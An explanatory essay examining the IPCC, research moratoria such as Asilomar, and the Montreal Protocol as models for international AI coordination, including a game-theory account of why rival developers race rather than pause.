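# Scientific Assessments, Research Moratoria and Treaties as Models for International AI Coordination

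## What are these models, and what are they meant to do?

International coordination on artificial intelligence (AI) is any agreement among governments, or among the companies that build AI systems, on what the technology can do, how dangerous it is, or what limits to place on it. Such agreements are new, so people who want more of them cite precedents from other fields. One is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reports to governments on the state of climate science. Another is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty under which states phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. A third is the research moratorium of 1974, when molecular biologists halted some of their own genetic experiments until they could discuss safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California, the following year.

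These precedents served different purposes. The IPCC assesses what scientists know, the biologists paused some of their own research, and the ozone treaty binds states. These purposes are easy to confuse, and proposals for AI are worse when they do so. A panel like the IPCC could not stop anyone from training a model, and a promise among companies to stop would not help governments judge whether stopping was necessary.

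### Assessing, pausing and binding

An assessment body is a standing group of experts that reviews existing research and reports to governments. *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments* (Clark, Mitchell and Cash, 2006) defines an assessment as a formal effort to assemble selected knowledge and publish it in a form useful for decisions. The best-known example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme created in 1988 and which has 195 member governments. The IPCC does no research of its own. Instead, thousands of scientists volunteer to review the published literature. Its reports are a basis for the UN climate negotiations, but the IPCC (2024) describes the reports as "policy-relevant but not policy prescriptive".

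An assessment body can therefore give rival governments a common account of the facts. This is difficult because, as Clark and colleagues note, many scholars of international relations expect governments to treat other countries' information as an attempt to manipulate them. An assessment body also cannot issue orders or review unreleased research. For AI, the shortage of research may be the more serious limit. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) sketched a "Commission on Frontier AI" modelled on the IPCC. They expected it to struggle because there was so little scientific research on advanced AI, and they also expected political interference.

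A moratorium is an agreed temporary halt to a defined kind of work. It is a form of self-regulation, in which a profession or an industry sets and applies rules for its own members. The biologists' moratorium of 1974 covered certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. Practitioners can act this way within months, without waiting for a legislature, and they know the work well enough to say which experiments look dangerous. But they cannot bind people who did not agree, and they usually cannot penalize those who agreed and then cheated. These weaknesses are worse when money is at stake. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that scientific rivals may manage to restrain themselves but that commercial rivals rarely do.

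A treaty, or convention, creates obligations between states, which can then pass laws that bind the companies on their territory. The Montreal Protocol did this for ozone-depleting chemicals. A treaty can also provide for inspections, trade restrictions or money for poorer members, none of which a group of scientists can offer. But it cannot bind a state that does not join, and it tends to be slow. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, an example given in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020), took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. Negotiations are slower still when more parties take part. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on a 26 per cent cut in tariffs. The trade round that began in 1986 took 91 months to reach a 38 per cent cut among 125 parties.

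Seeking wide membership can also weaken a treaty. Cihon and colleagues write that negotiators weakened the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate so that the United States could join on the president's authority alone, which left every other party with the weaker terms too. They also write that new technologies are especially hard to bring under a central regime when a few states have much more at stake than the rest, and when some states, or private industry, know far more than the other parties. They judged in 2020 that AI met both conditions, and nothing about the industry's development since then suggests otherwise.

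Ho and colleagues also describe three institutions for AI that follow other patterns. The first would set standards and possibly monitor compliance, like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The second would be a partnership to spread access to advanced systems. The third would be a joint safety laboratory comparable to CERN, the European particle physics centre. The laboratory would do research without restraining anyone, but its researchers might not get enough access to companies' models to do their work.

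### Three tests of an assessment

Studies of environmental science provide the most widely used explanation of why governments act on some expert reports and ignore others. In *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), Cash, Clark and colleagues argued that scientific information is more likely to affect decisions when it is salient (relevant), credible and legitimate.

*Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, an earlier working paper by Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), defines relevance, credibility and legitimacy more fully. Information is relevant if it bears on the choices a decision-maker faces and arrives in time to matter. It is credible if the user thinks the science meets standards of plausibility and technical adequacy. It is legitimate if the user thinks the process was unbiased and fair, and took account of the people it affects.

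All three depend on the audience's judgement. The same report may look credible to one government and suspect to another, and since most officials cannot check the science, they judge it by who took part and which organisation ran the process. Failing any one test can make an assessment ineffective, even if it does well on the other two. The Global Biodiversity Assessment of the 1990s addressed questions that the parties to the biodiversity treaty did not much care about, and they largely ignored it. Participants from developing countries objected that the early IPCC involved too few of their scientists.

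Improving one quality sometimes improves the others. For example, bringing in scientists from poorer countries can add missing knowledge, widen the range of questions and make the process fairer. But Cash and colleagues found that the three qualities often conflict, and the IPCC provided a clear example in 2014.

Each IPCC report comes with a Summary for Policymakers, a short text that government delegates approve line by line with the authors present. Approval makes the summary more legitimate, because governments had a say in it, and more relevant, because a government cannot easily dismiss in a negotiation what its own delegates accepted. In Berlin in April 2014, delegates used the approval process to cut material from the summary of a report about reducing emissions. Howard (2014), in *Data Deleted From UN Climate Report Highlight Controversies*, recounts that Brazil, China, Malaysia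 and Saudi Arabia were among the countries that objected to a section listing emissions by country and classifying countries by their economies. The country data was removed from the summary. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist and one of the report's authors, complained that governments would approve one section only after almost 75 per cent of its text was removed.

The underlying report was published intact, so no science was lost, but credibility still suffered. Another author, Charles Kolstad, said that people saw the summary as "a censored version of what we wrote". The authors disagreed about whether government approval was worth the loss of credibility. Navroz Dubash and his co-authors argued that approval gives the summary more weight than an ordinary technical report. David Victor, who had worked on the disputed material, replied that governments with a veto will use it to keep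 out whatever is politically inconvenient. Both sides are probably right, so it is hard to design a process that avoids the trade-off. An AI panel would face a similar trade-off in deciding whether to include scientists from the companies, who know the most about the systems and have the most to gain from a mild report.

### Why rivals race when both would rather pause

Even if an assessment passed every test and every developer believed it, developers might still not slow down. Economists call this a collective action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had acted together.

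The following game shows how. Two developers, A and B, each choose once whether to pause or race, without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs are invented, and higher numbers are better.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pausing and 2 by racing. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and since the game is symmetrical, the same holds for B. Both race and get 2 each, although both would have preferred the joint pause, which gives each of them 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Good intentions and a shared view of the danger change the result only if they change the payoffs.

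A penalty for racing, *f*, would change the payoffs. It might be a fine, a lost licence or a damaged reputation. A lone racer would get 4 − *f*, and two racers would get 2 − *f* each. If *f* is greater than 2, pausing is the better choice whatever the other developer does. If *f* is between 1 and 2, each developer does best by pausing if the other pauses and racing if the other races. A joint pause can then hold, but only while each side trusts that the other has stopped.

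The distinction matters because people describe the AI race in both ways. Fountain (2026) writes in *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause* that "No one wants to slow down unless everyone does". Taken literally, this describes the milder situation, in which developers would gladly pause if they could see their rivals pause, so reliable inspection might be enough. In the original table, inspection alone achieves nothing in a single round, because A would race even if it were certain that B had paused.

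Repeated dealings also help to sustain a pause. Suppose the two developers choose every month, with no penalty for racing, and each pauses until the other races, then races every month after that. A developer that cheats gains 1 point in the first month (4 instead of 3) and loses 1 point in every later month (2 instead of 3). If a point next month is worth a fraction *d* of a point today, the later losses add up to *d*/(1 − *d*), which is at least as large as the gain when *d* is one half or more. Reasonably patient rivals can therefore keep a pause going by themselves. They can't if cheating goes unnoticed or if a month's lead is enough to win outright. Some people in the industry fear that AI that helps to build its own successors could make early leads decisive.

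The three models act on different parts of this game. An assessment can change developers' beliefs about the payoffs. A developer persuaded that racing endangers the developer itself will value the racing payoffs, the 4 and the 2, less. A voluntary moratorium is the joint pause, sustained only by reputation and repeated interaction. A treaty can add the penalty and the inspectors if enough states join.

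The table leaves out the effects on everyone else. Two companies fixing prices face the same payoffs, and competition law exists to keep them from reaching the outcome that suits them both. A pause that protects the public and a pause that protects profits can look alike from outside, so an agreement among AI companies may need an antitrust exemption (permission for competitors to make agreements that competition law might otherwise forbid) and some reason to believe that it deserves one.

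### Why people are drawing the comparison now

In late 2026, a few companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in the United States, which compete with one another and with developers in China. The current interest in precedents follows a September 2026 call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development, which the heads of OpenAI and xAI quickly supported. The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026) backs a slowdown but says it is natural to suspect the companies' motives, including that they want a cartel. Homeland Security Newswire compares Asilomar with an industry in a "gold rush", in which Anthropic and OpenAI are both seeking dominance ahead of share listings that could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars.

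### The historical cases

For AI, the most relevant difference between the precedents may be who held the technology when someone tried to restrain it. Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* argues that scientists could abandon work on mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of natural biological molecules) partly because no commercial capital had yet gone into it.

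| Case | Date | Who acted | What they restrained or assessed | Who held the technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA moratorium | 1974–75 | Molecular biologists | Certain experiments joining DNA from different organisms | Mostly university and public laboratories |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | From 1979 | US nuclear utilities, after the Three Mile Island accident | Safety of reactor operation | The utilities themselves |
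| Montreal Protocol | 1987 | States | Production and use of ozone-depleting chemicals | A limited number of chemical manufacturers |
| IPCC | From 1988 | Governments and volunteer scientists | Assessed climate science, impacts and responses | No single group; emissions come from whole economies |
| Kyoto Protocol | Agreed 1997, in force 2005 | States | Greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries | Energy producers and users across those economies |
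| Bird flu research pause | 2012 | Influenza researchers | Experiments making the H5N1 virus spread more easily between mammals | A few specialist laboratories, largely on public money |
| Mirror life | From December 2024 | Scientists in and around the field | Creation of mirror-image organisms | Research laboratories, before commercial investment |

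## How does the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reach an agreed text?

Governments run the IPCC, but scientists write its reports. A report goes back and forth between them for years, under rules that let each side make the final decision on different matters. These rules are in an appendix to the IPCC's governing principles (IPCC, 2013).

Three working groups each write one volume of a full assessment. The first covers the physical science of climate change, the second its impacts, and the third ways of reducing emissions. The first group's volume for the Sixth Assessment came out in August 2021, almost four years after governments agreed on its outline.

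### From outline to final draft

Work begins with a scoping meeting, where experts draft an outline. Governments then decide at a plenary session whether to commission the report, and agree on its scope, outline, schedule and budget. This gives them considerable power, because the finished report has to conform to the plan. For the Sixth Assessment, they approved the outlines in September 2017.

Governments and observer organisations (outside bodies admitted to the panel's meetings) then nominate authors. Nominations for the 2021 volume closed in October 2017, and the working groups' bureaus chose the teams in January 2018. A bureau is a committee of experts whom governments elect. It can also pick scientists whom nobody nominated, and it must aim for a range of views, regions and experience. According to the IPCC, the 234 people selected included 198 lead authors and 36 review editors. About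 41 per cent came from developing countries or economies in transition, and 63 per cent had never worked on an IPCC report.

*Climate Change 2021: The Physical Science Basis* assessed more than 14,000 publications. When experts disagree and both views have significant scientific support, IPCC authors must describe both. They may use unpublished material only if they can justify it and reviewers can see it. AI companies' confidential test results would not qualify, because reviewers could not see them.

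Experts then comment on the first draft, experts and governments on the second, and governments alone on the final draft of the Summary for Policymakers. The IPCC counted 23,462 comments in the first round, 51,387 in the second and 3,158 in the third, from 1,891 experts and 47 governments. Climate Service Center Germany's *IPCC made easy* (2023) gives the same total of 78,007, or about 330 for each author and editor. Authors can reject any comment, even a government's, but review editors check that they have considered it properly. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies.

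Only about a quarter of the member governments sent comments. A ministry that has nobody to read the draft cannot use its right to review it, which is one reason poorer countries complain about the pace of the work.

Others complain that the IPCC works too slowly. Its chair, Jim Skea, defended the "very elaborate process of review" in a 2025 AFP interview (*'We Are Not In Crisis'*, International Business Times) and said the panel would lose authority if it compromised its procedures. That is a fair defence for climate science, where the main findings change little from year to year. It would be weaker in a field that changes faster, and *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) notes that the UN's new panel on AI has to report annually.

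### Line-by-line approval

Delegates approved the summary of the 2021 volume at a session from 26 July to 6 August. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 26 July* (2021) describes the session as the first full approval session held online.

If a delegate objects to a sentence, the authors explain the evidence or offer another wording. If that fails, a smaller group negotiates separately and returns with a proposal. A sentence passes once nobody objects.

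Governments have the final say on the summary, but it must be consistent with the chapters, and the rules call for consulting the senior authors to ensure this. In practice, delegates can remove statements more easily than they can insert them. An author can oppose a false sentence by citing a chapter that contradicts it, but can't use that argument to keep a true sentence that a delegate wants to drop. Delegates removed the country data this way in Berlin in 2014.

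Governments give the chapters a lighter endorsement. They "accept" them, meaning that they consider the chapters comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not gone through them line by line. The cover must state that governments accepted the report but did not approve it in detail.

| Stage | Who does the work | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Outline, schedule, budget | Experts at a scoping meeting | Governments, by consensus |
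| Choice of authors | Governments and observers nominate | The working group's bureau |
| Chapters and replies to reviewers | Lead authors, with review editors checking | Lead authors, subject to acceptance of the whole |
| Summary for Policymakers | Authors and working group co-chairs draft | Governments, line by line, within what the chapters support |

Authors may also have to change a chapter after the session to match the summary. One such revision caused a scandal in 1996. At a meeting in Madrid in November 1995, delegates from Saudi Arabia and Kuwait had fought the finding that people were affecting the climate, and the meeting eventually settled on "discernible" to describe the human influence. Benjamin Santer, the lead author of the relevant chapter, then revised it. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, accused the IPCC in the *Wall Street Journal*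 of corrupting peer review. Santer and his colleagues replied that they had been answering review comments, as the rules required, and the IPCC's leaders backed them. Requiring chapters to match the summary is sound, since a summary that contradicts its own report would be worse. But people are likely to be suspicious when scientists alter a text after meeting with governments, and the best available response is to publish the review comments and replies.

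Governments find it hard to disown an approved text because each has had several chances to object. Skea similarly says that the reports carry both the scientists' authority and "consensus among governments".

Governments can approve a report's text and still resist its political implications. In October 2018 they approved a special report on global warming of 1.5°C. Two months later, at the UN climate conference in Poland, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait blocked formal recognition of it. The Conversation's *Inside the political struggle at the IPCC* explains that they feared their approval would look like an endorsement of the 1.5°C goal. A government can also leave the IPCC, as the United States did in January 2026.

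### Words for uncertainty

IPCC authors must use calibrated language to say how sure they are. They express *confidence* on a five-step scale from very low to very high, based on how strong the evidence is and how far experts agree. Where they can estimate a probability, they use a *likelihood* term from the IPCC's 2010 guidance for authors.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100 per cent |
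| Extremely likely | 95–100 per cent |
| Very likely | 90–100 per cent |
| Likely | 66–100 per cent |
| More likely than not | Above 50 per cent |
| About as likely as not | 33–66 per cent |
| Unlikely | 0–33 per cent |
| Very unlikely | 0–10 per cent |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5 per cent |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1 per cent |

The ranges overlap, so a very likely outcome is also likely, and authors should choose the strongest term the evidence supports. The scale is also useful in approval sessions, because a delegate who wants to replace "very likely" with "likely" has to argue that the probability may be below 90 per cent, which is harder than saying the sentence sounds alarming.

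Ordinary readers do not follow the IPCC's likelihood scale very well. David Budescu and colleagues tested people in 24 countries for *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014) and found that they took terms such as "very likely" to mean probabilities closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended. Readers understood the terms better when the numbers appeared beside the words.

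The finding on human influence shows the language at work over three decades.

| Report | What the authors concluded |
|---|---|
| 1990 | The warming so far might be largely natural, and unequivocal detection of a stronger greenhouse effect was unlikely for a decade or more |
| 1995 | "The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate" |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases *likely* caused most of the warming of the past 50 years |
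| 2007 | Greenhouse gases *very likely* caused most of the warming since the mid-20th century |
| 2013 | Human influence was *extremely likely* the dominant cause of that warming |
| 2021 | It is "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land |

These statements make different claims, so they can't be read as one probability rising towards 100 per cent. The reports of 2001 and 2007 attributed most of the warming to greenhouse gases, while the 2013 report referred to human influence as a whole. The 2021 sentence states as fact that people have warmed the planet, using the word "unequivocal", which isn't on the likelihood scale. It doesn't include an amount, but the report separately gives a best estimate of 1.07°C of human-caused warming by 2010–2019, with a likely range of 0.8 to 1.3°C.

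### The glacier error and the 2010 review

In 2007 the second working group's volume stated that the Himalayan glaciers would very probably disappear by 2035 if the Earth kept warming at its current rate. No research supported the date. It came from a report by WWF, a conservation charity, which had relied on a magazine article. Reviewers had questioned the passage before publication, but their doubts were not properly addressed.

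After the error became a public scandal in early 2010, the IPCC asked for an outside review. Hicks and Ward note in *IPCC report writing process* that the InterAcademy Council, a body of leading national science academies, carried it out. In its report that August, the council's committee judged the assessment process successful overall, but recommended stronger review editors, clear labelling of sources that had not been peer reviewed, a conflict-of-interest policy, and an executive committee that could act between plenary sessions.

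The committee also criticised the panel's use of calibrated language. The 2007 volume on impacts had expressed high confidence in statements for which there was little evidence, including one that crop yields in some African countries might fall by up to 50 per cent by 2020.

Delegates had never gone through the glacier sentence line by line because it was in a chapter, but they had approved the crop claim, which was in the Summary for Policymakers. Line-by-line approval is therefore a poor check on accuracy. Delegates look for sentences that might hurt their country in a negotiation, and a mistaken date for melting glaciers doesn't hurt any particular country.

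Critics also attacked the panel for using reports that had not passed peer review. The council's committee rightly disagreed. In many poor countries, the effects of climate change are recorded mainly in reports by governments and charities, and a ban would leave those countries out. The IPCC (2011) revised its procedures at a session in Kampala, and its rules now include a protocol for investigating and correcting errors and guidance on using sources that have not been peer reviewed.

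### Does the panel understate climate change?

The more serious scholarly criticism is that the IPCC tends to understate climate change, whereas the glacier error exaggerated it. *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013), by Keynyn Brysse and colleagues, reviewed past predictions and found that scientists had underestimated at least some important changes, particularly in the first working group's reports. Brysse and colleagues argued that scientists value restraint and scepticism and worry more about looking alarmist than about looking complacent, an explanation that has little to do with governments. If that is correct, removing the government delegates would not solve the problem.

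Sea level provides the best evidence for their view. The 2007 report projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, but left out future rapid changes in ice-sheet flow because the IPCC did not think anyone could estimate them yet. The report disclosed this omission, but people who quoted the range often did not. *Comparing climate projections to observations up to 2011* (Rahmstorf et al., 2012) found that the sea had been rising about 60 per cent faster than the IPCC's central projection, while global temperature had matched the projections well.

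Later tests have been more favourable to the panel. *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) checked 17 temperature projections published between 1970 and 2007, including those in the IPCC's first four reports. Ten matched observed temperatures, and 14 did after the researchers corrected for differences between the assumed and actual emissions and other influences on climate. The IPCC's 1990 projection had been too warm. Even for sea level, Torbjörn Törnqvist and colleagues found in 2025 that a mid-1990s IPCC projection of about 8 centimetres of rise over 30 years was close to the actual 9, though it had underestimated the contribution from melting ice sheets.

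The panel's underestimates have tended to involve processes that scientists could not yet model, because leaving a process out of a projection amounts to assuming that it adds nothing. The 2021 report handled this better, giving the usual range for sea level but adding that a rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out under very high emissions. Delegates approved that sentence, so the approval process does not always remove bad news.

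Katharine Mach and colleagues (2016) studied approval more systematically in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, comparing drafts with the approved texts of the Fifth Assessment. They found that government review and approval generally made the summaries longer. Deletions like those in Berlin are not typical, though they attract attention.

### Pressure from governments

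Some governments start trying to weaken the text well before the approval session. In early 2025, delegates met in Hangzhou to negotiate the outlines for the Seventh Assessment. Portfolio's *Óriási károkat okozhat Trump lépése a globális klímaügynek* (2025) reports that Diána Ürge-Vorsatz, a vice-chair of the IPCC, complained afterwards that delegates had challenged terms such as "fossil fuels" and "Paris Agreement" and had replaced or deleted some of them.

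The longest dispute has been over the timetable for the Seventh Assessment. Robert Vautard, a working group co-chair, told Reuters that approving a timeline normally takes "a matter of minutes". Most governments want all three volumes by 2028, when they will complete the second "global stocktake", a review of progress under the Paris Agreement. Carbon Brief's *IPCC* (2024), an account of the first meeting on the question, reports that a few countries "strenuously objected" and so blocked a decision. Governments then failed to agree at five more sessions. Skea suspended the last of these, in Addis Ababa in October 2026, with neither a timetable nor a budget.

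*Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four schedules that delegates had before them by the end of the meeting in Addis Ababa. The one closest to the co-chairs' plan would finish the third volume in September 2028, and the slowest would finish it in July 2029. Delegates have fought over the timing for almost three years because the stocktake will guide national emissions targets and climate finance, and a volume that comes out in 2029 cannot inform it.

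Saudi Arabia, India, Russia, China and Kenya are among the countries that want more time. They argue, according to the Reuters article *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026), that a rushed process shuts out scientists from poorer countries, who struggle to publish in time or to take leave for unpaid work. "It wouldn't be inclusive," said Joyce Kimutai, who represents Kenya at the IPCC. Russia's economy ministry added that tying reports to negotiations threatens the panel's independence.

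The concern about inclusion is real but explains the deadlock poorly. The Least Developed Countries, which have the fewest scientists to spare, and the small island states both want the reports in 2028, according to Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026). Zambia suggested keeping the earlier date and helping developing countries take part, for instance by not letting review periods overlap. Several of the most determined opponents of that date are large oil producers. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reflections from the IPCC Plenary in Lima on the Road to COP30*, an observer at the 2025 session wrote that some governments had raised real capacity problems while others seemed to be stalling.

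On 4 December 2026, a resumed session agreed on a budget for 2027 and postponed talks on the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March. The IPCC announced that its work could continue. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that Vautard called the announcement "optimistic", even "misleading", because the work would continue under very difficult conditions.

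Requiring consensus lets a few governments block everything, and the scientists have no vote on the schedule. The defence of consensus is that majority voting would let outvoted governments disown the result, and the main reason for involving governments is to prevent that. This defence is persuasive for the content of a summary but much weaker for a publication date, because a date is not a finding that governments need to accept as true.

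### Did the reports produce the climate treaties?

Admirers of the IPCC often credit it with the climate treaties. Bommasani (2025) writes in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that each of the IPCC's six assessments has been "closely tied" to high-level international policy, and gives the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement as examples.

Major climate agreements followed some of the panel's assessments but not others. Governments adopted the UN climate convention in 1992, two years after the first assessment, and the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, two years after the second. The Paris Agreement of 2015 followed the fifth. But the third assessment came out in 2001, the year the United States rejected Kyoto. The fourth came out in 2007 and won the panel a share of the Nobel Peace Prize, but the Copenhagen conference two years later failed to produce a treaty.

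The same political interest may have produced both the IPCC's 1990 report and the climate convention that followed in 1992. The panel's original task in 1988 included proposing elements for "a possible future international convention on climate", so governments were already considering a treaty when they set it up. The special report on 1.5°C came after a treaty, because governments asked for it when they adopted the Paris Agreement.

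Treaty commitments also did not become stricter as the science became more certain. Rich countries accepted binding emissions targets at Kyoto, when the IPCC could only call human influence on the climate "discernible". By Paris, the panel was at least 95 per cent sure that people were the main cause of warming, but governments agreed to targets that each country sets for itself. This suggests that better evidence was not driving the treaties.

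The evidence is better for some narrower effects. The Kyoto Protocol requires countries to estimate their emissions with methods that the IPCC has accepted, and to convert other greenhouse gases into carbon dioxide equivalents using the panel's figures. Without an agreed method, negotiators could not have written a target covering several gases. IPCC findings also contributed to the 1.5°C goal in the Paris Agreement, according to Reuters, although small island states had been campaigning for that limit for years. The reports gave those states an argument that other governments had already accepted.

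None of this has made governments cut emissions fast enough. Bianet's *Holding climate science hostage* (2026), by someone who has taken part in IPCC work for over three decades, says that governments spent years accepting the reports while "dragging their feet on implementation". It cites a UN estimate that the world would warm by 2.6°C this century even if every country kept its current pledges. Still, the governments that want to delay the next reports evidently believe that the contents affect what other countries can ask of them, since they have spent almost three years fighting over the publication date.

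## When has scientific advice led to binding treaties, and what part did producers play?

The chemists who warned about the ozone layer influenced governments more than the IPCC has. They published their hypothesis in 1974, and by 1996 industrialised countries had almost entirely stopped making the chemicals they had identified. Experts also warned governments about biological and chemical weapons before states banned them in conventions that took effect in 1975 and 1997 respectively. Manufacturers backed the ozone treaty and helped to design the chemical weapons inspections. The biological weapons treaty has no inspections, and one of its founding members violated it on a huge scale.

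### From a hypothesis to a treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, nontoxic compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon. By the 1970s companies used them in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and insulating foam, and to clean electronics. The largest producer was DuPont, an American chemical company that sold them as Freon. In the mid-1970s it had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), which draws partly on accounts from DuPont officials.

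In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, proposed that CFCs were destroying ozone. The compounds do not break down in the lower atmosphere, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom (Cl) can then go through a two-step cycle:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (O₃) and passes it to a free oxygen atom, forming ordinary oxygen (O₂). Since the chlorine comes out unchanged, a single chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone overhead, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops.

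DuPont asked for time and, with other companies, put $3–5 million into academic research. It promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat, and warned that industries depending on CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans. Consumers didn't wait for the research. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other companies followed. Federal agencies then banned most aerosol uses, but European governments did not. Maxwell and Briscoe report that American manufacturers lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market because of the ban. It also left them with idle factories and prices that did not rise in real terms for more than a decade.

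In the early 1980s the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that CFCs would destroy 2 to 4 per cent of the ozone layer, down from earlier estimates of more than 10 per cent. Pressure for more regulation faded, and DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes.

Diplomats kept talking but could not agree on any cuts. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed states to cooperate on research and exchange information, and provided a framework for adding stricter agreements later. Two months afterwards, British Antarctic Survey scientists reported that ozone over their station had been falling by more than a third every spring. Nobody had predicted this "ozone hole", and scientists disagreed about whether CFCs or natural processes had caused it.

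States signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before scientists had settled that disagreement. Aircraft measurements over Antarctica linked chlorine to the hole soon afterwards. An alarming observation and a plausible mechanism were enough for governments to agree to binding limits without waiting for a scientific consensus, at least for a first cut of 50 per cent.

### What states agreed to in Montreal

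The protocol limited five CFCs and three halons (related compounds used in fire extinguishers). Governments later tightened the CFC limits twice within five years.

| Meeting | CFC limits for industrialised countries |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze at 1986 levels from mid-1989, 20 per cent cut from mid-1993, 50 per cent from mid-1998 |
| London, 1990 | 50 per cent cut by 1995, 85 per cent by 1997, complete phase-out by 2000 |
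| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75 per cent cut by 1994, complete phase-out by 1996 |

Developing countries with low consumption could delay each step by ten years.

The limits apply to a country's production and to its consumption, which the treaty defines as production plus imports minus exports. The treaty weights each chemical by its ozone-depleting potential, which is the damage a tonne does compared with a tonne of CFC-11. A country that makes 100 tonnes of CFC-11, with a potential of 1, and 100 tonnes of CFC-113, with a potential of 0.8, has a weighted total of 180. To cut that total by 20 per cent, or 36, it can make 36 fewer tonnes of CFC-11, make 45 fewer tonnes of CFC-113, or cut both by smaller amounts. Governments and companies could therefore start with whichever uses were cheapest to give up.

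Other clauses dealt with the fear that outsiders would take the business. The protocol could take effect only after countries accounting for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986, and numbering at least 11, had joined, so no producer country would be bound while its main competitors stayed free. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and from 1993 they could no longer subtract exports to non-members when calculating their own consumption. These trade rules penalized racing, in the terms of the game described earlier, because a country that stayed out would lose both customers and suppliers.

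Developing countries needed a different incentive. NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest* records that in March 1989 they opposed a faster timetable because of the cost. They also argued that industrialised countries, which consumed more than 80 per cent of CFCs, had caused the problem. At the London meeting in 1990, the richer countries agreed to a fund to help pay for the change, and China and India joined soon afterwards. The richer countries did not agree to make companies license their technology, and this suited DuPont.

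### The expert panels and the power to adjust

Article 6 of UNEP's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* requires the parties to assess its limits on these substances, beginning in 1990 and at least every four years after that. Three expert panels inform them. The Scientific Assessment Panel reports on the state of the ozone layer and the chemicals in it. The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel covers the effects of ozone depletion, such as damage to health and crops. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel reports on where substitutes can replace the chemicals, how soon and at what cost.

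The division of labour separates questions of chemistry from questions of cost. An atmospheric scientist can report that only a complete phase-out will restore the ozone layer without having to show that refrigerators would still work. The scientists who write the ozone assessment also settle its summary themselves, whereas government delegates approve the IPCC's line by line. They held their final meeting for the latest assessment in Geneva in July 2026 and have since published an executive summary. The main report is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

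Ho and colleagues list the Scientific Assessment Panel alongside the IPCC as a precedent for an AI commission. The technology panel is more unusual because many of its experts come from the companies whose products the treaty restricts. These experts work in committees for particular uses, such as refrigeration, foams and solvents. According to Andersen and Sherman, Stephen Andersen, an official at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), was a founding co-chair of both the panel and its solvents committee.

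Industry engineers knew things that the governments did not. Only people who built circuit boards could judge whether another process would clean them as well as CFC-113. The engineers also had a reason to exaggerate the difficulty of replacing CFCs. But the makers and users of CFCs had different interests, and a company that had solved a problem could contradict a competitor that called it insoluble. In 1989 the technology experts concluded that industrialised countries could cut CFC use by more than 95 per cent by 2000. Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the ozone negotiations, considers these technology assessments crucial to the rapid tightening of the treaty, partly because the engineers took home solutions that their companies could use.

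The arrangement worked less well for methyl bromide, a soil fumigant. Many growers had no replacement they liked, and experts argued for years over whether the existing alternatives were good enough. The treaty allowed exemptions for "critical uses", and in 2005, when industrialised countries were supposed to have stopped using methyl bromide, the United States obtained an exemption for more than a third of its 1991 consumption. Industry experts were most useful where their employers expected to be able to switch to alternatives.

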